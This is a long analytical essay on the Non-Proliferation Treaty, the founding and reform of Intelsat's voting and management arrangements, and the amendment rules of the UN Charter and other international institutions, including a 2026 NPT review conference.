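Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty counts only states that tested before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon States, so a state cannot gain that status through later advances. The IAEA Board, by contrast, can decide in any year that another state has become one of the most advanced in nuclear technology. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, according to the text on the UN disarmament office's website, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. This was eighteen months after the cut-off date, so no government could hurry a test to meet it.

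Five states qualify: the United States, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 1945, the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). To qualify, a state did not have to help write the treaty or even approve of it. France refused to take its seat in the Geneva committee that negotiated the text. China belonged to neither the committee nor the UN, and called the draft a "hoax". Both joined in 1992 as nuclear-weapon states, although neither counts as a founder of the treaty under the definition of a founding power.

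The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states are also the permanent members of the Security Council, but they did not get their seats because of nuclear weapons. Governments signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. The two groups did not match until the People's Republic of China took over China's seat in 1971.

### What each class owes

| Article | Nuclear-weapon States | All other parties |
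|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over nuclear weapons or help a non-nuclear state to get them | Must not make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | No duty to accept inspections | Must accept IAEA inspections of all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy; those able to help others must cooperate | The same |
| V | Must help make any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available cheaply | May receive those benefits |
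| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |

Article III also requires every party to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states only under inspection. All five nuclear-weapon States have since opened some civil plants to inspectors, but they do so voluntarily and choose which plants.

The duties differ most in how other states can check them. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is missing from a reactor in Japan, but Article VI provides for no inspectors, deadline or list of measures, so governments still argue over what would breach it. Article I also leaves the five considerable freedom. It forbids them to help non-nuclear states build weapons but allows them to help one another, as the United States does when it supplies Britain with missiles. The United States also keeps nuclear bombs in allied countries and argues that this is lawful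 because it retains control of them.

### Two identical drafts

Ireland, rather than either superpower, brought the idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to the UN General Assembly, which unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. The U.S. Department of State's official history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, reports that Washington was at first cool to the idea because an agreement might interfere with NATO's nuclear arrangements. One planned arrangement was a fleet of nuclear-armed ships under joint NATO control. The Soviet Union insisted that any treaty rule out the fleet because it would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

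The United States and the Soviet Union settled the treaty's basic prohibitions, Articles I and II, between themselves, according to a chapter from the PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, although the Americans also had to bargain with their allies. On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva, which they co-chaired. The Soviet Union had declined to submit a joint document. In July, soon after the Arab-Israeli war, it had found the prospect of tabling the treaty embarrassing.

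The drafts left Article III blank. West Germany, Italy and other members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, already had their own inspectors and did not want the IAEA to replace them. The final text lets states conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which allowed Euratom to negotiate as a group.

### What the other states asked for and got

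*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) reproduces American memoranda on how to win over the non-nuclear states. One from April 1967 described their "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The following month, Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the Americans that the treaty should lead to disarmament rather than a weapons freeze. Secretary of State Dean Rusk would not accept a legal requirement to disarm, and noted that France and China were not taking part.

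The superpowers conceded only part of the disarmament article that Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed in September 1967. His text would have bound "each nuclear-weapon State" to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the elimination of stockpiles and of the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. The final Article VI replaces this list with "effective measures" and binds "each of the Parties", so Mexico has the same duty to negotiate as the United States. Sweden later secured an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament. The article would not exist without pressure from the non-nuclear states, though in Burr's account American and Soviet negotiators accepted it mainly to gain votes.

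Mexico wanted the advanced countries to have a "duty" to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Washington and Moscow refused, but accepted Nigeria's milder proposal that they "facilitate" its spread, which became part of Article IV. Mexico also proposed Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions, which has had virtually no effect because the United States treated every nuclear explosive as a weapon.

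The August draft had no end date. Italy, a NATO member, proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for each party that had not given notice. Instead, Article X gave the treaty 25 years, after which a conference would decide its future by majority vote. Some governments thought 25 years was too long. Australia's prime minister opposed giving up the nuclear option for that period, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Article X also kept each party's right to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

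The committee's other members failed to get firmer commitments. Burma asked for specific steps such as a test ban and a halt to weapons production. Romania, the only Communist member that did not support the draft, wanted the parties to decide what to do if the nuclear powers had not taken disarmament measures within five years. It also asked the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties. Nigeria wanted those powers to defend any non-nuclear state that came under nuclear attack or threat.

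The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the reprint in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). A week later the Security Council adopted a resolution on security assurances, which recognised that the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately against nuclear aggression. Any of those members could veto such action, so the assurance was weakest against an attack by one of them.

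At Pakistan's initiative, the General Assembly decided in 1966 to hold the Conference of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States, which opened in Geneva at the end of August 1968. More than ninety non-nuclear states attended, and the nuclear powers that came could speak but not vote. Delegates wanted protection against nuclear attack and more technical help, but they could not agree on a binding guarantee. By the time the conference opened, governments had been signing the treaty for eight weeks, so delegates could make recommendations but not change the text.

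### India's refusal

India objected on grounds of equality and security. Its ambassador in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, argued that every party should promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons and should be subject to inspections. He also criticised Article I for letting nuclear powers assist one another. The treaty he wanted would have stopped existing arsenals from growing as well as new ones from appearing.

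India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. India demanded a "credible" security guarantee, and after China's first thermonuclear test, in June 1967, Indian diplomats spoke of a "fresh sense of urgency". The Soviet Union had suggested a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none, but this didn't interest India because China was not going to sign the treaty. The cut-off date sharpened India's objection to the treaty because it offered nuclear-weapon status to China, which had boycotted the talks, and denied it to India, which had taken part. Historians can't easily separate India's security fears from its objection to this inequality. A better guarantee might have persuaded India to join despite the inequality, but nobody offered one that it found credible.

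India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it peaceful. India had not signed the treaty, so the test broke no duty under it. Had India signed, the label would not have helped, because the treaty bans "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, considered the test a breach of its separate understanding with India. The main consequence was that the United States and other suppliers tightened their controls on exports of sensitive technology.

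In May 1998 India tested again and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The Security Council condemned both and recalled that neither could have that status under the treaty. India could join only as a non-nuclear state, which would mean giving up its weapons. South Africa joined on those terms in 1991, after dismantling six bombs it had built but never exploded.

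The legal bar to nuclear-weapon status has mattered less to India over time. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, exempted the country from the rule that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. India gained access to civil nuclear trade while keeping its arsenal.

### The term becomes indefinite

Article X let a simple majority of parties decide whether the treaty continued indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". This gave the non-nuclear states a power that the five nuclear states could not veto. The majority could not end the treaty at once, but a short extension would have forced the nuclear states to ask for another one later.

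The parties had disagreed about the purpose of their meetings from the beginning. At the first review conference, in 1975, the three nuclear-weapon States that had joined wanted to strengthen inspections and recruit more members, while most non-aligned countries wanted to examine critically how the parties had carried out the treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. In 1995, the United States and Russia campaigned together for an indefinite extension, according to another PIR Center chapter (2025). Both could point to reductions, and the American representative Laurence Scheinman said his country was dismantling up to 2,000 warheads a year, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

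Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year terms. But Canada had collected more than a hundred co-sponsors for an indefinite extension, enough for a majority, and on 11 May 1995 the conference adopted it without a vote. In return, the non-nuclear states received:

- a stronger review process, with preparatory meetings in most years;
- a set of principles that promised a test-ban treaty by 1996 and early talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons;
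- a resolution, which the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored, calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

States without nuclear weapons have received little in return. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it. The fissile material talks stalled, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone.

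Critics say the privilege of the five nuclear-weapon States was locked in when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, because the parties permanently gave up the only decision about the treaty they could take without the five's consent. Any amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon State that is a party. The duty to disarm still has no deadline.

The treaty's initial 25-year term gave states without nuclear weapons limited leverage over the nuclear powers. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew until the mid-1980s, while the term was still running, and shrank most after the Cold War ended. Letting the treaty lapse would also have freed every party's neighbours to build nuclear weapons, so many of the states that could threaten to end it would have been harmed if they had done so. This helps to explain why so many of them supported the indefinite extension.

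### The 2026 Review Conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. The United States wanted the text to state that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran objected to this and to the omission of any criticism of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites anonymous diplomats for this account. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision, so no state had to block it openly.

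Observers disagree about how much Iran explains the conference's failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, as in the two previous failures. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The successive drafts support the second view, at least in explaining why few delegations fought for the text. The draft shrank from thirteen pages to eight, and Flatoff and Kimball found that the five, though quarrelling over one another's arsenals, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

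According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions from the draft included criticism of growing arsenals and a call for a successor to New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, which expired in February. The principle that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons was also deleted. Non-nuclear states had wanted this on record as their understanding of the 1995 extension decision. They kept support for the test-ban treaty in the draft, despite American efforts to remove it.

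The five also escaped closer questioning about their own conduct. Early drafts required them to present national reports in interactive sessions during every review cycle. Elbahtimy (2026) recounts in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the last draft limited this to the next cycle and to a "private plenary". He saw widespread indifference to the text even among the treaty's traditional supporters. He argues that failed conferences matter because a treaty also depends on its political authority.

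The conference decided by consensus, so Iran or any other party could block an agreement as effectively as the United States could. But blocking an agreement leaves the existing terms in place, and those favour the five. The treaty remains in force whatever happens at its conferences, and the next one is due in 2031.

### Whom the treaty protects

On one reading, the treaty mainly entrenches five states. They keep their weapons legally, avoid compulsory inspections and can block any change to the rules. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and they held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to figures from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Russia and the United States hold 90% of these. The total is far below the Cold War peak, but 56 years after the treaty took effect, it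 is hard to call the inequality temporary, as Article VI implied it would be.

On the other reading, the treaty mainly protects non-nuclear states from one another. Italy need not fear a German bomb, nor Argentina a Brazilian one. A state could not obtain such promises from its neighbours just by giving up nuclear weapons itself, and inspections make the promises believable. The treaty's origins support this reading, since Ireland and Sweden pressed for an agreement while Washington hesitated. It is also supported by the fact that France and China kept their arsenals outside the treaty for more than two decades. The five nuclear-weapon states built their weapons through their own programmes, and the treaty gives them recognition and fewer rivals.

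The second reading better explains why nearly every state belongs, but it doesn't justify the treaty's terms. Romania's proposal to check on disarmament every five years would have left the ban and the inspections intact, and India's demand would have extended inspections to every state. Neither would have made Italy or Argentina less safe. The superpowers might have refused to sign a treaty with those clauses, but that would show their bargaining strength, not that the non-nuclear states needed the terms as written.

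## American control of early Intelsat and how it ended

Intelsat's members obtained a review much sooner than the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who had to wait 25 years before they could reconsider its term. When the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in August 1964 to relay telephone calls and television by satellite, an American company received a majority of the votes and the job of running the system. In return, the United States agreed to negotiate permanent terms by the end of the decade.

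### Why Washington wanted a world system

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man, Yuri Gagarin, into space on 12 April 1961. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, and Kennedy announced both to Congress on 25 May. The satellite system promised a quick success because the United States already led in that technology. This account comes from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which argues that governments could develop advanced artificial intelligence on Intelsat's pattern. That argument gives the paper a reason to emphasise Intelsat's achievements, but it cites established histories and describes American motives candidly.

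The telephone company AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, had told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. Its satellites would have orbited at medium altitude, where they move across the sky, so the system would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. Most international calls ran between North America and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve Africa or Asia.

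The Kennedy administration wanted satellite communications to serve developing countries, to keep them from communism and draw their economies away from the former colonial powers. It came to prefer geostationary satellites, which orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator and match the Earth's rotation, so they stay above the same spot. Three of them can cover nearly all the inhabited world, and they need simpler ground stations. The Defense Department also wanted stations that troops could carry.

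### The 1962 Act and COMSAT

The administration argued for much of 1961 about who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred a private owner because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could deal with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise that created a private company with a public task, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT).

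Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half of COMSAT's shares and the general public the other half. Each group chose six of the fifteen directors, and the President appointed the remaining three. COMSAT was formed on 1 February 1963. In an anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978) described its mandate as establishing a global system with organisations in other countries "as expeditiously as practicable". Its first sale of shares, in June 1964, raised $200 million, and AT&T was the largest buyer.

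The Act committed the United States to working with other countries before American officials had asked any of them or thought much about what form the arrangement should take.

### A few rich partners

Within a month of the Act, the administration decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared the Soviet Union would use UN talks to cause delay. It also wanted weighted voting, and expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country. The preamble to the 1964 agreement nevertheless quotes the principle from a 1961 General Assembly resolution that satellite communications should be available to all nations without discrimination. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, could join later, on terms the founders had fixed.

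The Americans expected most opposition to come from Europe, where governments owned the cables and radio links to their present and former colonies. European governments met three times in 1963 and negotiated as a bloc. They considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. After an exploratory meeting in Rome in February 1964, the negotiators finished in Washington that summer.

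### Votes under the interim agreements

Each participant's share, called a quota as in the IMF, determined its part of the costs, its ownership and its votes. The negotiators based the shares on estimates of international telephone traffic, and the United States made more international calls than any other country. According to Forethought, the negotiators also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

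Suppose, using invented figures, that the participants make 100 units of international calls and the United States makes 55 of them, a 55% share. If it can also count 15 units of long-distance domestic calls and nobody else has any, its share rises to 70 out of 115, or 61%. Every other participant's share falls, although its traffic hasn't changed.

The treaty lists the resulting percentages but no formula. They stayed fixed as traffic changed and were adjusted only when members joined, left or declined to pay extra costs.

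The opening American share was 61.0%, according to both the English and French texts of the annex in the UK Treaty Series. The nineteen shares add up to 100% only with that figure. Forethought gives 60.1%, probably because it swapped two digits.

The difference matters because newcomers could together hold up to 17%, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion to make room for them. If newcomers reached that ceiling, the American share would fall from 61.0% to 50.63% (61.0 × 0.83). From 60.1%, it would fall to 49.9%, and the United States would lose its majority. The annex therefore supports the floor of about 50.5% that Forethought reports, but not the starting share Forethought gives.

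The table shows how the votes would have changed if newcomers had reached their ceiling.

| Group | Opening share (%) | Share with newcomers at 17% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European participants | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

By 1973 Intelsat had more than sixty members from outside the original list, so on average each of them could hold less than 0.3%.

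The governing committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States could carry them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision required a larger majority, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches, the terms for new members and COMSAT's fee. The supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. The United States initially held 61 votes, so these decisions needed at least 73.5.

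The rule gave the United States a veto without naming it. If the largest member holds *s* per cent of the votes and objects to a proposal, the others hold 100 − *s* per cent and need *s* + 12.5. They cannot pass the proposal if *s* is above 43.75, and the American share could not fall that low.

The rule also obliged the United States to find partners. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, four fewer than it needed, so Europe could block a decision if it stayed united.

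After sixty days without agreement, the extra votes required for some of these decisions fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The United States could then proceed with the support of only Canada, Australia and Japan, whose shares totaled exactly 8.5. Britain's share was 8.4, so its support alone would not have been enough. Under this rule, Europe could delay the project but not stop it. The lower figure applied only to the choices Washington cared about most, which concerned the first satellites and the first global coverage, planned for 1967. Forethought doesn't mention this limit.

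New members weakened Europe more than the United States. The required 12.5 votes stayed fixed as Europe's share shrank. Once newcomers held about 4.4%, they could supply those votes together with Canada, Australia and Japan, and a united Europe could no longer block anything alone. At the 17% ceiling, the United States and the newcomers could have passed any decision without Europe, Canada, Australia or Japan. This would have been difficult in practice, because a member needed 1.5% to have a representative on the committee and most newcomers had to form groups to reach that. Forethought reports that the committee took most decisions unanimously, but each side knew how a vote would go.

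### Manager and largest owner

The 1964 agreement also made COMSAT the manager of the system. COMSAT prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose most contractors, signed the contracts in its own name and operated the satellites. It worked under the committee's general policies, but it also cast the American votes on that committee and, as the largest owner, could veto any alternative to what it proposed. Its fee needed the support of other members, but they could not lower it without COMSAT's agreement.

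COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, from the American company Hughes when the agreement opened for signature. The other participants had to pay their share of this spending, with interest, within four weeks of joining. Early Bird went into orbit in April 1965. The treaty assumed the whole programme would cost $200 million, of which COMSAT owed $122 million, Britain $16.8 million and Japan $4 million.

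European governments hoped that membership would bring work to their own industries. Under the treaty, the committee and COMSAT had to buy the best equipment at the best price. They were to spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares only if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, and even then 61% would go to American firms. European companies had little experience and rarely matched American bids. Pelton (2025) names Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace, all American, among Intelsat's suppliers from the late 1960s to the 1980s.

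Members could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts for free within the Intelsat system. But the treaty excluded inventions concerning launch rockets, which a country would need to put a rival system into orbit.

The treaty's preamble called for a "single global" system, but the treaty did not expressly forbid rival ones. The United States used its control of launchers to enforce that aim. Presidential directives in 1965 and 1967 barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat.

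### The talks of 1969 to 1971

Article IX of the interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent terms and the United States to call a conference within three months of receiving the report. The new arrangements had to be open to all ITU members, protect existing investments and allow every party to contribute to general policy. They did not have to end the American majority, and the committee had to consider whether to continue the interim arrangements "on a permanent basis".

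The United States began preparing early, submitting a paper on the permanent arrangements to the committee on 3 October 1967, according to the collection *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*. The collection also lists American positions on procurement, patents and benefits to developing countries. Another paper dealt with CETS, the body through which European governments coordinated their position on satellites.

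The first conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. The conference's index of documents, *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969), lists the committee's report among the papers before the delegates. The delegates set up another committee to reduce the number of competing proposals, and it met three times that year. At the second conference, in early 1970, Japan and Australia offered a compromise, from which a working group drafted a treaty. The final conference began in April 1971, and any change to the unresolved parts of the draft needed a two-thirds majority. The delegates agreed the text in May, and the treaty opened for signature on 20 August.

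The new treaty, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), could take effect only if two-thirds of the existing parties, together holding two-thirds of the quotas, accepted it within eighteen months. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so the treaty could not take effect without American acceptance. It came into force in February 1973, eight days before the deadline. If it had missed the deadline, the interim terms would have continued.

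### What changed in 1973

The definitive agreements based each member's share on its use of the satellites. The companion Operating Agreement (published by Malta's foreign ministry) required shares to be recalculated every March from the charges payable in the previous six months, with a minimum of 0.05% per member. A country whose traffic grew faster than everyone else's now gained ownership without negotiating. Votes on the Board of Governors, which replaced the old committee, depended mainly on international traffic, which still included calls between places separated by the high seas, such as California and Hawaii.

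No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, however large a share they represented. The Board divided any excess equally among the other governors, which helped small members most. With 21 governors, for example, an American share of 52% would exceed the cap by 12 points, and each of the other twenty would receive 0.6 points, raising a governor with 1% to 1.6%.

A substantive decision could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes. Under that rule alone, any member with more than a third of the votes could have blocked a decision, so a 40% share would still have been a veto. But the treaty also let all but three of the governors pass a decision regardless of their share of the votes. To block a decision under both rules, the United States needed three other governors on its side.

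Each member also had one vote in two other bodies. The Assembly of Parties, made up of governments, dealt with broad policy and amendments. The Meeting of Signatories, made up of the governments or telephone organisations that had invested, set general rules on matters such as charges. Forethought's summary describes voting in this second body as weighted, but Article VIII gives each signatory one vote. The amendment rule followed the same pattern as the Board's. Two-thirds of the parties could change the treaty if they held two-thirds of the shares, and 85% of the parties could do so whatever their shares. After 1973, therefore, no single country could protect its position by blocking an amendment.

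COMSAT lost the management more slowly. It kept the work for six years under a contract that reimbursed its costs and paid a fixed annual fee. At first a Secretary General represented the organisation, but the treaty forbade him to supervise COMSAT and let him only observe its major contract negotiations. A Director General with real authority had to take over by the end of 1976. COMSAT's contract ended in 1979, fifteen years after the company became manager.

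Members could also build separate satellite systems. They had to consult the Board about technical compatibility for domestic services, and the Assembly for international services. The Assembly also considered whether a new international system would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". Both bodies could only make recommendations, and systems built purely for national security were exempt. The preamble still described a single global system as the goal, but Intelsat now had no legal means of protecting one.

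By the mid-1980s, when Intelsat had 109 members, COMSAT's share was 23%, according to *Great Satellite Shootout*, an article from the free-market Cato Institute. The 40% cap no longer mattered, and COMSAT no longer held a third of the votes. Annual recalculation of shares had further reduced American influence without a new agreement, whereas at the IMF such a change would have needed American consent.

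### Rivals and privatisation

Intelsat's first rival was Intersputnik, which the Soviet Union proposed in 1968 and founded with its allies in 1971. Intersputnik gave every member one vote, which Intelsat had refused to do in 1964, but it stayed small because most governments evidently valued good connections more than equal votes. Countries that wanted to call New York or London had to connect to the system that the Americans and the British used. Pelton, who saw early Soviet satellites in a Russian museum, also thought them significantly behind those that Intelsat bought.

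Competition from Intelsat's own members did more damage. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and the United States followed in 1974. In 1977 seventeen European countries signed an interim agreement for Eutelsat, a regional system, and its own first satellite went up in 1983. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat on international routes, and from 1988 fibre-optic cables took much of the transatlantic telephone traffic.

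Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same service, so when competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, it also had to cut them for poor countries, where its costs were harder to recover. The rule had served the original purpose of reaching developing countries, but after the Cold War Washington had less reason to pay for that. A US Senate committee report on a bill to reorganise the satellite organisations still listed service to "poor, remote and lesser developed countries" as an aim, but the committee expected competition to achieve it. Congress passed the bill in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company in July 2001.

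A small intergovernmental body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), remained to protect the public service commitments. Its members also kept an interest in the orbital positions and radio frequencies Intelsat had used, which they call their common heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) says that several of those positions have been lost in recent years. The government responsible for registering one of them asked to cancel the registration four days before an amendment to protect such positions took effect.

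COMSAT became part of the American defence company Lockheed Martin in 2000. Two years later the FCC (2002), the American telecommunications regulator, let Lockheed Martin and COMSAT transfer licences to the privatised Intelsat, which took over part of the business of COMSAT, its former manager. The FCC also accepted foreign ownership of Intelsat above the usual 25% benchmark. Since July 2025 Intelsat has belonged to SES, a Luxembourg-based company.

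### The deadline, Europe and the American stake

The written duty to renegotiate could not have ended American control by itself. It required a report and a conference, and it set only a target date for new terms. The United States could have attended every session, rejected the result and kept its majority. But the duty put renegotiation on the agenda without anyone having to win a vote, whereas in the old committee COMSAT could have blocked even a recommendation to amend the operating terms.

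Europe's growing capacity seems a more promising explanation, because European governments had insisted on the review expecting to have more to bargain with later. But that capacity was still small in 1971. France and Germany launched Europe's first communications satellite, Symphonie, in 1974, and had to use an American rocket. Ariane, the first successful European launcher for such satellites, did not fly until 1979. In 1971 Europe had the prospect of building these things, and it controlled the ground stations and telephone networks at the other end of many American calls. Both gave the United States reason not to insist on a lasting majority. They probably explain the permission for separate systems better than they explain the 40% cap.

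The best explanation for Washington's consent is that it had less at stake by then. The decisions that mattered most to the United States had been made early, above all the choice of geostationary satellites that could serve the whole world. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing, when the rival Soviet system was still only a proposal. According to Forethought, American negotiators had always expected to accept weaker permanent terms in exchange for early control, and had tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. American companies also wanted to launch domestic satellites, so the United States had its own reasons to relax the principle of a single system.

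Levy's *INTELSAT* (1975), an academic study written soon after the change, argues that the new arrangements arose because a single agency could no longer accommodate governments' interests as they learned what satellites could do. This explains the separate systems well, but it explains less about the new voting rules, since members could have allowed rival systems without changing how they voted. The United States gave up a voting majority that it could legally have kept, after it had already obtained most of what it wanted from that majority.

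## Amendment rules that let founders block reform

American control of Intelsat ended because the members replaced its founding treaty. In the other institutions, a founding power can keep its privilege as long as it can prevent such a replacement, which depends largely on who must agree to change the founding text. The table compares these rules, and its last column lists each state that can block a change by itself.

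| Text | Who must approve a change | Who must then ratify or accept it | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 108 | Two-thirds of the General Assembly's members | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members | Each permanent member |
| UN Charter, Article 109 | Two-thirds of a review conference | As under Article 108 | Each permanent member |
| IMF Articles | Governors, by a majority of votes cast | Three-fifths of members, with 85% of all votes | United States |
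| World Bank (IBRD) Articles | Governors, by a majority of votes cast | Three-fifths of members, with 85% of all votes | United States |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VIII | A majority of parties, including all nuclear-weapon States and all parties then on the IAEA Board | The same | Each nuclear-weapon State and each party then on the IAEA Board |
| IAEA Statute | Two-thirds of those voting at the General Conference | Two-thirds of members | Nobody |
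| Intelsat, replacing the interim agreements | A conference of the parties | Two-thirds of parties, with two-thirds of quotas | United States |
| Intelsat, definitive agreements | Assembly of Parties | Two-thirds of parties with two-thirds of shares, or 85% of parties | Nobody |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the most states a veto. Seven countries without nuclear weapons had designated seats on the IAEA Board of 2023–24 and belonged to the treaty: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, Japan and South Africa. Designated members rarely lose their seats, so most of these seven have something close to a permanent veto over amendments. Finland rotates its seat with other Western European states, so, like elected members, it has a veto only while it sits on the Board. It can then block an amendment as easily as the United States can, but the veto is less useful to Finland. A non-nuclear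 state would most want to change the terms that favour the five nuclear-weapon states, and a veto can only prevent change. The parties have never amended the treaty.

The IMF's requirement that three-fifths of members accept an amendment also gives small states some protection, because any 77 of the 191 members can block one, however few votes they hold. A high threshold and a lack of interest can preserve a text almost as well as a veto. The IAEA Statute gives no state a veto, yet its 1999 amendment still lacks enough acceptances.

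### Two stages under the Charter

The text of both Charter articles appears in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*. Article 108 is for specific amendments, which the General Assembly adopts itself. Article 109 provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter, in four steps:

1. Two-thirds of the Assembly's members, now 129 of 193, vote to hold the conference and fix its date and place.
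2. Any nine members of the Security Council agree.
3. The conference, in which each state has one vote, recommends changes by a two-thirds majority.
4. The changes take effect once two-thirds of UN members have ratified them, including all five permanent members.

No permanent member can veto the first three steps. The Council has ten elected members, so nine of them could approve a conference even if all five permanent members voted against it. Any of the five can block the fourth step, ratification, without announcing a refusal, because a change cannot take effect until all of them have ratified it. Democracy Without Borders' *United Nations charter reform and the unfulfilled promise of San Francisco*, an advocate's essay, notes that the Charter sets no deadline for ratifying. Supporters of reform could therefore wait for a reluctant permanent member's government to change, but that member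 could also delay for decades without penalty.

### The review promised in 1945

The smaller states at San Francisco could not remove the veto, so many of them asked to set a date for reconsidering it. *Upholding the San Francisco Promise* (Sharei, 2018) reports that 33 of the 50 participating states had recorded objections to the proposed Security Council by the third week of the conference. India's chief delegate, Ramaswami Mudaliar, said his country could accept the Yalta formula for ten years, provided that amendments after that did not require the five permanent members to be unanimous.

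The great powers did not agree to this, but they accepted what became Article 109(3). It said that if no review conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could then call the conference. Any amendment it proposed would still need ratification by all five permanent members. The delegates also put on record that a member need not stay in the UN if an amendment won the necessary majority but failed for lack of ratification.

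The Charter promised only a vote on whether to hold a conference, though campaigners, who call this bargain the San Francisco promise, often describe it as a promise of a conference within ten years. The political understanding may have gone further. According to Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026), John Foster Dulles, who was in the American delegation, later acknowledged that the Charter had won acceptance only because it assured members "an opportunity to review it in the light of experience".

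The General Assembly voted on schedule, deciding on 21 November 1955 that a review conference "shall be held at an appropriate time", and the Security Council agreed on 16 December. The decision passed even though the Soviet Union voted against it and France abstained (Sharei, 2026, *Reviving Article 109*). This is the best evidence that no veto applies to calling a conference.

The Assembly also set up a committee of all members to choose a date. It renewed the committee six times between 1957 and 1965, each time accepting advice that it was too early. In December 1967 it voted to keep the committee "in being" without asking for another report, and the committee has not met since.

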